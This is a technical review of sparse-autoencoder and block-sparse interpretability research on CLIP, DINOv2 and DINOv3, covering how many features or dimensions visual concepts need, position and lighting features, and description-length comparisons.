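A learned dictionary avoids the limits of a word list, and it can show how fidelity depends on the number of active features. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one that recovers an embedding in stages. Their *Matryoshka* autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, reconstructs each embedding several times during training, from the strongest entry, the strongest two, the strongest four, and so on in powers of two. The loss is a weighted sum over all these copies:

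$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i} \alpha_i\, \|x - \hat{x}_{k_i}\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_{k_i}$ is the copy made from the $k_i$ strongest entries, and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. Every smaller set is part of every larger one, so the strongest few entries have to make a usable rough copy by themselves, and the later ones refine it. After training, the user can keep any number of the strongest entries, or every positive one.

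Zaigrajew and colleagues compared several autoencoders on ImageNet, each with eight times as many entries as the embedding has numbers. They also trained a classifier on the original embeddings and checked how often it gave the same answer for the autoencoder's copy as for the original.

| Autoencoder | Entries at zero | Variance explained | Cosine similarity | Same classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
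| Top-k, 64 entries | 95% | 82.8% | 0.912 | 93.0% |
| Top-k, 256 entries | 90% | 98.9% | 0.994 | 98.7% |
| Matryoshka, small sets weighted more | 83% | 99.3% | 0.997 | 98.7% |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | 75% | 99.8% | 0.999 | 99.5% |

Zaigrajew and colleagues present the Matryoshka results as a better compromise between sparsity and fidelity than earlier methods, but the codes are still long. If 17% of the entries are active in a dictionary eight times as wide as the embedding, the code has about 1.4 active entries for every number in the original vector, and with equal weights it has two. These shares are approximate, because a strict limit of 64 entries would leave at least 98% at zero, not 95%. Still, a nearly perfect copy of the embedding appears to take hundreds of features.

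A small number of features explains most of the variance in CLIP's image embedding. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained autoencoders on a larger version of CLIP and found that one active feature explained 31.3% of the variance, 20 explained 66.8%, and 50 explained 74.9%. The last 30 features added only about eight percentage points. Twenty features, roughly the length of a SpLiCE description, still leave about a third of the variance unexplained, even though the autoencoder's directions are learned rather than fixed in advance.

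The most active features change least when an autoencoder is retrained. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained autoencoders with 4,096 features on the image and text embeddings of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. They measured each feature's *energy*, its average activation across the dataset. The 512 features with the highest energy accounted for 99% of the total. When they retrained an autoencoder from a different random start and matched the two sets of features, the average similarity between matched features was 0.16 overall and 0.92 for the top 512.

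This makes it hard to list CLIP's concepts, because the rare, specific features that look most like concepts are the ones that change from run to run. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi point out in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) that reconstruction error can't be used to determine which run is right. The stable core isn't purely a set of concepts, since some of its strongest features perfectly separate images from text and may record little more than whether the input is an image or text.

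### Measuring whether a feature has one meaning

Pach and colleagues wanted to know whether learned features are *monosemantic*, meaning that each responds to one recognisable thing. Their score compares every pair of images in a large collection:

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}$$

Here $a_n$ is the feature's activation on image $n$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of images $n$ and $m$ according to DINOv2. A pair counts only if the feature is active on both images. As an invented example, suppose a feature has activations of 1 and 0.8 on two photographs of parrots and 0.1 on a photograph of a ruler. If the parrots have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler, the score is 0.75. If the ruler instead had an activation of 1, the score would drop to 0.35.

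To compare the score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed 71 people pairs of image sets, each set taken from one feature, and asked which set was more focused on a single thing. Each of the 1,000 questions received three answers, and the majority answer matched the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6%, barely above chance, when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

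The best single neuron in each CLIP layer that Pach and colleagues tested scored 0.01. The best autoencoder feature scored at least 0.57, even when the dictionary was no wider than the layer. At that width, about 90% of the features scored higher than the original neurons, so sparsity can separate meanings without added width. Wider dictionaries contained more high-scoring features in total, but the share of features with high scores peaked at four times the layer's width and was lower in the widest dictionaries than in the narrowest. Allowing fewer active features also raised the scores but reduced fidelity, as described above, so they settled on 20 active features as a compromise.

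With dictionaries 64 times the layer's width, the best feature scored a perfect 1.00 in every layer. But a feature active on just two nearly identical photographs would also score close to 1. Like the WordNet test of DINOv2's features, the score also favours concepts over percepts, because DINOv2 represents a snowfield and a wedding dress differently even if they are equally bright. Choosing dictionaries by this score could make a vision model look more like a collection of object detectors than it is.

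### Is it vision or the captions?

CLIP learned to match images with captions, which may explain why words describe its embedding well. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) analyzes a simplified, linear version of CLIP's training. With the text vectors fixed at their own optimum, the best vector for an image is a scaled and shifted copy of its caption's vector. Two images with the same caption therefore get the same vector, however different they look. A model that reached this optimum would have a word-like embedding whether or not sparse concepts are a natural way to represent images.

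Real CLIP embeddings heavily favour text that appears in the image. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested 90 images of colour words printed in the wrong ink, such as "RED" in blue. In 87 of them, the image vector was closer to the text vector for the written word than to the one for the ink colour. One of SpLiCE's lists for a street photograph also included the text on a sign. Captions probably repeat the words in a picture more often than they mention the colour of the lettering, which would explain both results. The embedding may still record the ink colour, since the test only shows which of the two words is closer.

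Vision models can learn selective features without captions. Pach and colleagues included WebSSL, which was trained without any text, and its best features were about as monosemantic as CLIP's. They scored 0.79 with a dictionary as wide as the layer and 0.92 with one four times as wide, compared with 0.82 and 0.89 for CLIP. These scores cover only the best feature from each dictionary, and the researchers fixed the number of active features at 20 in advance. The results are evidence that some clear concepts arise from images alone, but they don't show that a short list describes WebSSL's embeddings as well as it describes CLIP's.

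Papadimitriou and colleagues found that nearly all the high-energy features in the four models were active almost exclusively for images or almost exclusively for text. This is another departure from the simplified theory, in which an image vector is a copy of its caption's vector and should activate the same features. Part of the split comes from the autoencoder, because a slight difference between the two kinds of input can decide whether a feature is among the top $k$. Many of the features' directions were almost unrelated to the difference between images and text, and features for matching images and captions often pointed in similar directions.

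### What the words leave out

One could test directly what SpLiCE omits by subtracting its reconstruction from the image vector and checking whether hue, lighting or secondary objects can be read from the remainder. Nobody appears to have done this yet, but several studies from 2026 provide indirect evidence.

Autoencoders reconstruct CLIP's image vectors less accurately than its text vectors. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) tested both on the same dataset of captioned photographs. With 32 active features, the residual error was 0.33 for images and 0.195 for text; with 128, it was 0.22 and 0.14. This fits the idea that an image vector contains visual detail that its caption lacks, although the vector could also contain more objects than the caption names.

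Manesco, Jodas and colleagues (2026), in *SPACE*, assume that the remainder is style. Their method for recognising objects across photographs, clip art and other kinds of picture splits each image vector into a part in the space spanned by the text vectors for the class names and a remainder at right angles to that space. It reached 83.6% accuracy on a benchmark with 65 kinds of object, compared with 82.5% for the best earlier method they tested against. They also retrained the last part of CLIP's image network, so the gain doesn't show what the remainder contains. Another of their benchmarks has only 12 classes, whose text vectors span at most 12 dimensions. Everything else in the picture then counts as style, including any object outside those classes.

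Some of the remainder is probably content. SpLiCE lost the most accuracy on VOC 2007, whose photographs often show several kinds of object. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in *Sparse CLIP*, where they built sparsity into CLIP's training instead of adding it afterwards. They widened the embedding to 55,296 numbers and set negative values to zero, which left an average of 281 to 469 active features per image, depending on the model and the dataset. Average zero-shot accuracy was as good as in an ordinary CLIP trained on the same data, but the sparse models were worse at finding the right caption for an image. The ordinary CLIP's first choice was correct 62.7% of the time, compared with 59.9% for one sparse model and 57.0% for a sparser one. They suspect that the sparse models concentrate on the dominant subject, while the captions in that test usually mention several.

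The embedding also encodes appearance, but it may not do so in a separate part that could be isolated by subtraction. *StyleComposer* (2026) rotated the hues of five scenes by 23 different amounts, leaving the content and layout unchanged, and also rendered each scene in 12 textures, such as mosaic and embroidery. The same change of colour or texture moved CLIP's vector in different directions depending on the scene. Adding a single "embroidery" direction to the words that describe the content would therefore only approximate how the embedding represents an embroidered picture.

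## DINOv2: selective concepts alongside features that are always on

Captions may account for much of the word-like structure in CLIP's embeddings, so a model trained without them is a useful comparison. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained a vision transformer with a billion parameters on curated images without captions or labels. They then trained smaller models to reproduce its outputs. The smaller models beat OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on most benchmarks for whole images and for individual pixels.

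DINOv2 is trained without captions, using two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. Each scores an image against 128,000 learned prototypes, and the student learns to match the teacher's scores. The student also receives images with some patches hidden and learns to predict the teacher's scores for those patches, using another 128,000 prototypes. Predicting these scores is easier for a network that represents where the patch is and what surrounds it, so this training plausibly rewards information about layout as well as content.

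### Eight features per token, 2,088 per image

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 dictionary entries on one of the smaller DINOv2 models. The model turns an image into 261 tokens of 768 numbers each. Of these, 256 represent patches in a 16-by-16 grid, one is a summary token, and four are *register tokens*, which belong to no patch and can hold information about the whole image.

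To make the features more stable from one training run to the next, the team required every dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real activations. They grouped the activations from 1.4 million ImageNet images into 128,000 clusters and built the entries from the cluster centres. They also used a variant of the top-k rule that keeps the largest feature values across a batch of tokens. Each token has eight active features on average, but a complicated patch can have more and a plain one fewer.

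These eight features explained more than 88% of the variance. The team chose the number eight, so the finding is that so few features can reconstruct so much. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty used hundreds of features per token on the earlier DINO model and on CLIP's patches, but the comparison is rough because the models, layers and fidelity differ. The unexplained variance may matter more for appearance than for content, since depth estimation needed higher fidelity than classification did in the later model DINOv3.

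With eight active features on each of 261 tokens, a whole image has 2,088 activations. If no two tokens shared a feature, the image would use 6.5% of the dictionary, compared with 0.025% for one token. Neighbouring patches of fur or sky probably share many features, so the number of distinct features should be well below 2,088, though still more than eight.

### Three features for position

Fel and colleagues compared how often each feature was active with its average strength when active. Rare features could be very strong, and frequent ones were mostly weak. Three features were exceptions because they were active across the entire dataset, at fairly low strength. One indicates that a token is on the left of the image, another the right, and the third the bottom. The team concludes that DINOv2 has a hybrid code of a few universally active features and thousands of selective ones.

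"Always on" may mean active somewhere in every image, not active on every patch. To be useful, a feature for "left" must at least weaken toward the right of the image, and it may switch off there. A clearer example from the dictionary is a feature that is active on the summary token of every image and on no other token. It is active in every image but on only one token in 261, or 0.4%, far below the 10% at which Sun and colleagues call a feature dense.

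The hybrid supports only part of the expected contrast. Every patch has a brightness, a colour and a position, but the three outliers concern only position. The autoencoder may have split brightness and colour among many selective entries, as happened to curves in InceptionV1. A rule that keeps only the strongest entries could also drop a quantity that is always present but contributes little. Some concepts seem to include brightness information. Some pairs of entries point in nearly opposite directions, and one such pair responds to white shirts and black shirts. This looks like a brightness scale that applies only when there is a shirt.

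### From separate places to two coordinates

Evidence for position also comes from a test that doesn't use the autoencoder. Fel and colleagues took activations from a million images and trained a linear classifier at every layer to identify which token each activation came from. The classifiers were nearly perfect in the early layers and remained precise up to about layer 8 of 12, after which their accuracy collapsed for patches. They could still recognise the summary and register tokens in the final layer.

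The classifier learns one direction for each of the 256 positions. Over the same layers, these directions go from spanning many dimensions early on to lying close to a plane in the final layers. The team compares this change with two codes neuroscientists have described in the brain. *Place cells* each respond to one location, while in an *axis code* each dimension carries a continuous value, such as horizontal position.

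A plane can hold the coordinates of every patch. The patch in row 5 and column 12 could be the point (12, 5), and a classifier could identify it exactly if nothing else affected the activation. But neighbouring patches would be only one step apart, and variation in what the patches show could easily blur the difference. With a separate direction for each position, even neighbours are far apart. The small distances in a plane may be why the exact position is lost while the left, right and bottom of the image remain distinguishable.

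The code for position therefore becomes denser with depth. It changes from one direction per place, which is sparse because a patch occupies one place out of 256, to two coordinates, which are dense because both have a value for every patch. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found a similar change from features for single rows, columns or patches to more diffuse ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if networks began with dense percepts and gradually replaced them with sparse concepts.

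Position accounts for only a modest part of how patches differ within an image. When the team computed the principal components of one image's tokens, position was mainly related to the third to fifth components rather than the two largest. They also removed the position directions and coloured each patch by its first three remaining components. The colours still changed smoothly across the image and followed the outlines of objects.

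### Always-on features in language models

Language models also have frequently active features. Sun and colleagues traced those in Gemma 2 2B to the model's activations by removing the features' directions and retraining the autoencoder. One could run the same test on DINOv2 by removing the plane of position, retraining the autoencoder, and checking whether the three position features disappear.

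They also measured how often frequent features come in opposed pairs, as left and right do in DINOv2. Each feature $i$ has a pattern $e_i$ in the encoder and a direction $d_i$ in the dictionary, and its score is

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

If another feature is opposite in both respects, both cosines are close to −1 and the score is close to 1. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern appeared in both GPT-2 and Gemma, and with two kinds of autoencoder.

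These features represent more than position. In Gemma's early layers, some are active on nouns, verbs and other words that carry meaning, but not on words like "the". At the end of the network, the frequent features mostly concern the model's output. In layer 25, about 20% of them raise or lower the probability of words that begin with a particular letter. About 40% overlap much more than most features do with directions that have little direct effect on which word comes next. At least one pair of these tracks how uncertain the prediction is.

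A feature that is active most of the time can still carry a concept, but the concept can vary from passage to passage. In the middle layers, Sun and colleagues found opposed pairs of features that seem to mark the current topic, though the topics change from text to text. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When the team pushed Gemma's activations towards one side of a pair, the text it generated tended to shift towards the matching topic. A second language model judged the results. It found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when given examples from the same passage, and 53% to 80% when the examples came from other passages.

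Frequent activation is therefore weak evidence that a feature is perceptual. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features they found and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of several sparse ones.

### Which features each task uses

Frequency also doesn't show what a feature is for. Fel and colleagues examined this with *linear probes*, simple readouts trained on DINOv2's activations to classify images, mark out the objects in them, or estimate depth. If $A$ contains the activations, $W$ the readout's weights, $Z$ the codes and $D$ the dictionary, then

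$$AW^{\top} \approx Z\,(DW^{\top})$$

The matrix $DW^{\top}$ gives the effect of each feature on each output. Multiplying a feature's effect by its average activation gives its contribution to the task. Classification used a broad range of features, while the other two tasks used smaller and more similar sets.

For many ImageNet classes, one of the most important features was active everywhere except on the object. The team calls these *Elsewhere* features. In a November 2025 blog post on *Into the Rabbit Hull*, they describe the typical class as having two dominant features, such as one active on the rabbit and another active on everything around it. The second feature is active only when the rabbit is in the picture, so it is not a general background detector. To confirm this, the team hid random parts of each picture and measured the effect on the feature, running the model 8,000 times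 for each explanation. Hiding the animal affected the feature most, even though the feature was active on other patches.

An Elsewhere feature is useful because the classifier's input includes the average of all the patches as well as the summary token. If a rabbit covers 50 of the 256 patches, an Elsewhere feature on the other 206 contributes about four times as much to the average as an equally strong feature on the rabbit. It also remains active if something hides part of the rabbit. In the conference version of the paper, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) interpret these features as a form of negation ("the object exists elsewhere, but this token is not the object") but allow that they may simply spread evidence for the class across the image. The masking test is consistent with both interpretations.

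Under either reading, an Elsewhere feature is a concept by this report's definition, since most images don't activate it. But it can be dense within an image that does. In a photograph of a rabbit on grass, for example, it can be active on most of the patches. A heatmap of its activity would also make it look as if the model relies on the grass, when the feature depends on the rabbit.

The features used for object segmentation fit the split between sparse concepts and dense percepts less neatly. The 50 most important ones were all active along outlines, such as the edges of animal ears, towers or sea urchin spines. Outlines are a low-level visual property found in nearly every photograph of an object, but most patches don't lie on one. Like edge cells in the visual cortex, these features are selective at each location even though the property they describe is common across the scene. Some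 are also specific to a kind of object, so a feature for the edges of ears is absent from most pictures.

Depth is a better example of a perceptual quantity, because every visible surface has one. To find out what DINOv2's depth features respond to, the team altered images in five ways, including blurring, warping, and filters that removed shadows or kept only fine detail. The 100 most important features fell into three main groups according to which changes affected them:

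- Some respond to perspective, such as lines that converge in the distance.
- Others respond to shadows and gradual changes in lighting.
- A third group responds to changes in the fineness of texture, including the contrast between sharp and blurred areas.

Many features had mixed responses, so the groups overlap. Converging lines and cast shadows are also missing from many places in an image. A dense quantity such as depth can therefore depend on selective cues, and a dictionary may contain no feature for depth itself even when a readout can estimate depth everywhere.

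The register tokens hold another kind of information about appearance. Hundreds of features are active only on these four tokens, compared with one that is active only on the summary token. From the images that activate these register features, the team concludes that they represent properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur, artistic style and lens distortion. Motion blur affects how a picture looks, but most pictures lack it, so a feature for it can be as sparse as one for "rabbit". The model also needs to record such properties only once per image, unlike the colour of each patch.

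### Concepts as landmarks

The entries in the DINOv2 dictionary were more similar to one another than random vectors are, and much of their variation lay in relatively few dimensions. Standard sparse autoencoders are based on the assumption that features are nearly independent directions, spread out to limit interference. Part of this difference could come from the method, because entries built by averaging real activations share whatever those activations have in common. The team also notes that an autoencoder will learn more entries for the directions in which activations vary most.

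They propose an alternative, the *Minkowski Representation Hypothesis*. Its basic unit is an *archetype*, a landmark point in the space of activations, such as a typical rabbit among animals or brown among colours. The archetypes belong to groups called tiles. A token's activation is a sum with one term for each active tile, and each term is a *convex mixture*, a weighted average of that tile's archetypes:

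$$x = \sum_{i \in S}\; \sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}_i} z_{ij}\,a_j, \qquad z_{ij} \geq 0, \qquad \sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}_i} z_{ij} = 1$$

Here $S$ is the small set of active tiles, $\mathcal{T}_i$ is the set of archetypes in tile $i$, and $a_j$ is an archetype. As an invented example, a brownish patch of a rabbit, a quarter of the way across the image and halfway down, might have these weights:

| Tile | Weights |
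|---|---|
| Animal | rabbit 0.9, cat 0.1 |
| Colour | brown 0.7, white 0.3 |
| Position | top left 0.375, top right 0.125, bottom left 0.375, bottom right 0.125 |

This is a version of the additive mixture of manifolds in which each shape is the region enclosed by a set of landmarks. As in that model, only a few tiles are active, and position would always be in $S$. Because the weights in an active tile must add up to one, they can't all be zero, just as a visible surface must have some colour. The hypothesis also implies that many concepts need more than one dimension. Fel, Kowal and Byun later reported this for most concepts in the vision models they examined in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*.

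The hypothesis draws on the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's theory that concepts are convex regions, in which any point between two examples of a category also belongs to the category. It also draws on how attention, the operation by which transformer tokens exchange information, works. An attention head outputs a weighted average of a set of vectors, with positive weights, so its output lies in the region those vectors enclose. The layer then adds up the outputs of its heads. The set of all totals formed by adding one point from each region is called a *Minkowski sum*.

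The proof covers only what one attention layer can output, and the hypothesis is broader. The vectors that a head averages come from the image, so the regions change from image to image, whereas archetypes should stay the same. Every head also contributes to every token, so attention alone doesn't explain why only a few tiles would be active. And a layer's activations include the outputs of earlier layers and of other, nonlinear operations.

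### How well the evidence fits

Fel and colleagues offer three observations from the last layer and describe them as compatible with the hypothesis, not as proof.

Straight paths between pairs of tokens soon left the region where real activations lie. Paths that hopped between neighbouring activations stayed close to it, but they do so by design. A Minkowski sum of convex regions is convex, so a straight line between two points in it should never leave it. The result can still fit the Minkowski hypothesis if different tokens use different tiles, or if real activations fill only part of the permitted region, but curved manifolds would produce it too.

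For the second observation, the researchers described all of an image's tokens as mixtures of a few archetypes from a single tile. Ten archetypes per image were enough to match or beat the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. Those archetypes and their weights take about 10,300 numbers, compared with about 200,000 (261 × 768) for the image's activations. But the method can choose new archetypes for every image, while the autoencoder has to use one dictionary for all of them. The result is good evidence that the tokens of one image occupy few dimensions, but weaker evidence for landmarks shared across images.

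Third, archetypes tend to be active in groups, as they would be if they belonged to tiles. The autoencoder's features showed no such clear groups, so this structure may depend on the method used to find it.

### Steering and recovering the parts

The hypothesis would change how researchers *steer* a model, which means altering its activations to change its behaviour. The usual method adds a multiple of a feature's direction, and nothing in the method limits how large the multiple can be. If concepts are landmarks, steering has an end point. Writing $m_i$ for the contribution of one tile and $a_j$ for the target archetype, one could replace $m_i$ with

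$$(1-t)\,m_i + t\,a_j, \qquad 0 \leq t \leq 1$$

At $t = 1$ the patch is as brown as the colour tile allows, and pushing further would produce an activation unlike any real one. The team suggests this could explain why the benefits of steering often level off or reverse at high strengths. The same would happen if activations lay on curved shapes without landmarks, so the levelling off doesn't favour this hypothesis over that one.

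This kind of steering also requires separating $m_i$ from the other tiles' contributions, and the team proves that a Minkowski sum doesn't generally have a unique set of parts. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of two triangles, one of them upside down, but also of three line segments. The same set of activations could therefore come from two factors with three landmarks each or three factors with two each. The proof uses only the shape of the set. How often each activation occurs could narrow down the possibilities, given assumptions about how the factors vary. Fel and colleagues instead propose using attention weights and the activations of earlier layers, where the heads' contributions can still be told apart.

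## DINOv3: how many numbers one visual concept needs

If a concept is a region of activations rather than a single direction, as the Minkowski hypothesis holds, locating an activation within that region takes several numbers. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues estimated that DINOv3 needs two to four numbers per concept, or about three on average. DINOv3 is Meta's 2025 successor to DINOv2 and also learned from images without captions. To make the estimate, the researchers trained their three kinds of block-sparse featurizer on the last layer of a version that represents an image as 196 patch tokens of 768 numbers each. The estimate depends on how much detail a description must keep, how one measures dimensions, and whether each block holds exactly one concept.

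### How much detail each task needs

A description can leave out variation that no task uses. To measure how much of the variation is unused, Fel's team rounded every number in the patch activations to the nearest multiple of a step size, using 13 settings from no rounding to very coarse steps. They then gave the rounded activations to linear probes they had trained on the unrounded ones.

| Task | Score | R² needed |
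|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | Share of correct labels | About 0.8 for almost no loss |
| Marking out objects in ADE20k (segmentation) | Overlap of predicted and true regions | About 0.8 for almost no loss |
| Estimating depth in NYUv2 | Share of pixels within 25% of the true depth | About 0.9 to keep 95% of the score |

An R² of 0.8 allows very coarse rounding. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the rounding step can be about 1.5 standard deviations. More than half of the numbers then round to zero, and nearly all the rest round to plus or minus one step.

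This supports only part of the split between concepts and percepts. Depth is a perceptual quantity and needs more detail, but segmentation also involves where things are, and it tolerates as much rounding as classification. This may be because the probe labels each patch separately. The grid already gives the location, so the activation only has to identify the kind of thing. Classification and segmentation both have categories as answers, and rounding does no harm until it pushes an activation across the boundary between two categories, whereas depth lies on a continuous scale. The detail a task needs may therefore depend on whether its answer is a category or a continuous quantity, and a perceptual question with two answers, such as "light or dark?", might tolerate coarse rounding too.

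In another test, the same team trained new probes on the featurizers' codes instead of the activations. The codes did better than the original activations at classification but only approached them at segmentation and depth. Segmentation therefore followed the same pattern as depth, unlike in the earlier test. Rounding spreads small errors over all directions, while a featurizer can drop a weak quantity entirely and still reach an R² of 0.8, so the two methods can reach the same R² without preserving the same information.

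### Counting bits instead of features

Researchers can't use reconstruction fidelity to choose the block size, because fidelity rises with every block, active block or direction they add. Fel and colleagues therefore compared description lengths, meaning the number of bits needed to send an activation to someone who already has the dictionary. At a given fidelity, they prefer the autoencoder that needs the fewest bits. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) had proposed judging sparse autoencoders this way in *Interpretability as Compression*, and Pearce and Sharkey also co-wrote *Structuring Sparsity*.

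They tried this on handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest ones learned features that looked like whole digits, and needed many bits to specify which of their many features were active. The least sparse ones learned small fragments, and needed many bits to specify the values of the active features. Autoencoders of intermediate sparsity gave the shortest description, with features that resembled pen strokes shared by several digits.

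The code with the fewest active features does not always take the fewest bits. Suppose a code encodes "bird" only when "animal" is active. It has more active features than a code with separate entries for birds and for other animals, but Ayonrinde and colleagues show that it takes fewer bits, because it sends nothing about birds when there is no animal.

For a block-sparse code, the description length of an activation $x$ has four parts:

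$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(r) + \frac{1}{N}L(D)$$

- The *support* specifies which $k$ of the $G$ blocks are active.
- The *code* $z$ gives the values inside those blocks.
- The *residual* $r$ is whatever the blocks leave unexplained.
- The *dictionary* $D$ contains the directions themselves, and its cost is shared among the $N$ tokens it serves.

The permitted error is $\delta$. Including the residual brings every description to about the same fidelity, so a poor featurizer needs extra bits to correct its errors.

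In the code and the residual, a number with variance $\sigma^2$ takes about $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\sigma^2/\delta)$ bits each time it is sent, where $\delta$ is the permitted error. That is 2 bits if the variance is 15 times the permitted error, 1 bit if it is three times, and only 0.2 bits if it is a third. Going from an R² of 0.8 to the 0.9 that depth estimation needs halves $\delta$, which adds at most half a bit per number. By the team's formula, a dictionary of 8,192 blocks of four directions adds only about 1.4 bits per patch when shared among 250 million patches, roughly the number in ImageNet.

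Blocks can save a great deal on the support:

| | Single directions | Blocks of four |
|---|---|---|
| Units to choose from | 32,768 | 8,192 |
| Active units | 64 | 16 |
| Active values | 64 | 64 |
| Bits for the support | 664 | 164 |

Both dictionaries contain 32,768 directions, but in the block dictionary one label identifies four of them. The block code saves 500 bits only if both codes need the same 64 active values, which requires directions to occur in groups of four. If an image patch instead contains 64 unrelated one-dimensional concepts, all in different blocks, 64 blocks must be active. Identifying them takes 536 bits, 128 fewer than identifying 64 single directions, but the code has 192 additional values. If those take more than two-thirds of a bit each on average, the block code is longer.

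### Shortest with small blocks

Fel and colleagues trained 288 featurizers with 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, 8 to 64 active blocks, and 1 to 32 directions per block. In the Grassmannian version, the directions within a block are at right angles to each other. At the 20% error that classification tolerates, this version gave its shortest descriptions with two to four directions per block. It beat single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity tested.

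The other two versions agree less closely. The vanilla version, which learns its encoder and decoder separately, did best with one to three directions, so in some settings a block had no advantage over a single direction. The group lasso version tolerated the largest blocks but left more residual. The differences in length around the best block size were small, and the team considers the direction of the effect reliable but not the exact numbers.

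The best block size also fell as the dictionary grew. A large dictionary can cover a varied concept with several small blocks. A small dictionary might have a single block for dogs, with coordinates for their size and coat, while a large one might have separate blocks for terriers and hounds, each needing fewer coordinates. The number of dimensions per concept therefore depends partly on how finely the dictionary divides concepts.

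Unlike the worked example above, each of the team's curves keeps the number of blocks and the number of active blocks fixed as the blocks grow. The support therefore takes the same number of bits to encode, while a code with three directions per block has three times as many active values as a code with one. Larger blocks do better on these curves because they save more bits on the residual than the extra values add.

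An activation can also be transmitted without a dictionary, by sending all 768 numbers directly. If the permitted error is 20% of the average variance, this would take at most about 990 bits by the same formula. With a dictionary of single directions, specifying which 64 are active takes 664 bits alone. The team compared blocks with single directions but not with sending the numbers directly, so their results don't show that a dictionary gives the shortest description.

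The same question arises for language. Ayonrinde and colleagues estimated that an autoencoder for GPT-2 needed 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the activation directly. They acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the autoencoder reproduced only 93% of the variance. If the direct method were allowed the same error, it would need at most about 1,500 bits. Using the formula that takes fewer bits to encode the support would also reduce the autoencoder's total to about 1,100, so it might still need fewer bits than the direct method, but the difference would be much smaller. They also require that people can understand each feature separately, which rules out the raw activation no matter how few bits it takes to send.

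### What "about three" measures

A block may not use every direction it contains, so Fel's team estimated how many it does use by calculating the *stable rank* of its values, which is their total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction. It is 1 if the values vary along one line and 16 if they vary equally along 16 directions. The average levelled off near three, even in blocks of 16, and the team's blog post adds that the stable rank rarely exceeded four.

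A block with a stable rank of three can need more than three numbers to describe it. For example, a hypothetical block with a variance of 15 along one direction and 2 along each of fifteen others has a stable rank of 45/15, or 3, but keeping only its three strongest directions would lose more than half of the variance. Its *effective rank*, which is based on how evenly the variance is spread, is about 11.5.

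The team also calculated effective ranks. In blocks of 16, the vanilla and Grassmannian versions had effective ranks of about 60% to 66% of the available dimensions, or about ten. The group lasso version had about 17%, or just under three. These figures all describe the same network, so "about three" depends on the chosen measure as well as on DINOv3.

In InceptionV1's curve block, the first Fourier mode carries 59% of the variance. If the mode's two dimensions share that variance equally, the block's stable rank is about 3.4, but an accurate copy of the loop takes six numbers. Three is therefore better understood as the number of strong directions in a typical block than as the number of values needed to describe a concept completely.

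### Finding a class with one block

Fel and colleagues also tested whether single blocks correspond to recognisable categories. For every ImageNet class, they fitted a direction within each block to best separate that class from the others. They scored each image by the highest value among its patches along that direction, then kept the block that detected each class best.

They measured detection with the *F1 score*, which combines the share of flagged images that belong to the class with the share of the class's images that are flagged. If a collection contains 50 rabbit images and a detector flags 50 images, 40 of which show rabbits, both shares are 0.8 and so is the F1 score. Blocks had higher F1 scores than single directions at every sparsity, and the advantage grew with block size.

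Some of this advantage comes from the test itself, because the researchers can fit a direction to the labels within a block of four but have nothing to fit with a single direction. A block can also score well on a class without representing that class specifically. For example, a block for dogs could score well on terriers if terriers occupy one side of it.

Their comparison of activity maps doesn't use labels. They mapped the activity of each of the eight strongest concepts in an image over the 14-by-14 grid, then added up the differences between neighbouring patches in each map. With 64 active blocks, the maps for blocks of four were about five times smoother than those for single directions. One would expect this if single directions each cover part of a concept that a block represents as a whole.

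### One block for sunlight and another for shadow

Lighting is a better test of how the model represents appearance, because it can change while the object stays the same. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D objects, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while moving a simulated sun around and above them. They ranked the blocks by how closely each one's contribution to the activation followed the lighting across all twelve objects.

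Two blocks stood out, one that followed how much sunlight reached the object and one that followed how much shadow the object cast. Both were active on every model. As the sun circled the object, the norm of the sunlight block rose and fell with the true amount of light at every sun height tested.

This is good evidence that DINOv3 represents lighting separately from the object. The DINOv2 dictionary was more limited. It had a pair of features for white and black shirts, and features on its register tokens for the lighting of the whole picture. In DINOv3, the information is in the patches, and the blocks' activity also shows which parts of the image are lit or shaded.

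It is less clear that the sunlight block is always on. The block's norm is meant to measure presence, but it followed the amount of light. A dim surface would give the block a small norm, and the block could then fall out of the top $k$, so darkness would be represented as the absence of the feature. Activity on twelve rendered objects also doesn't show how often the block is active in ordinary photographs.

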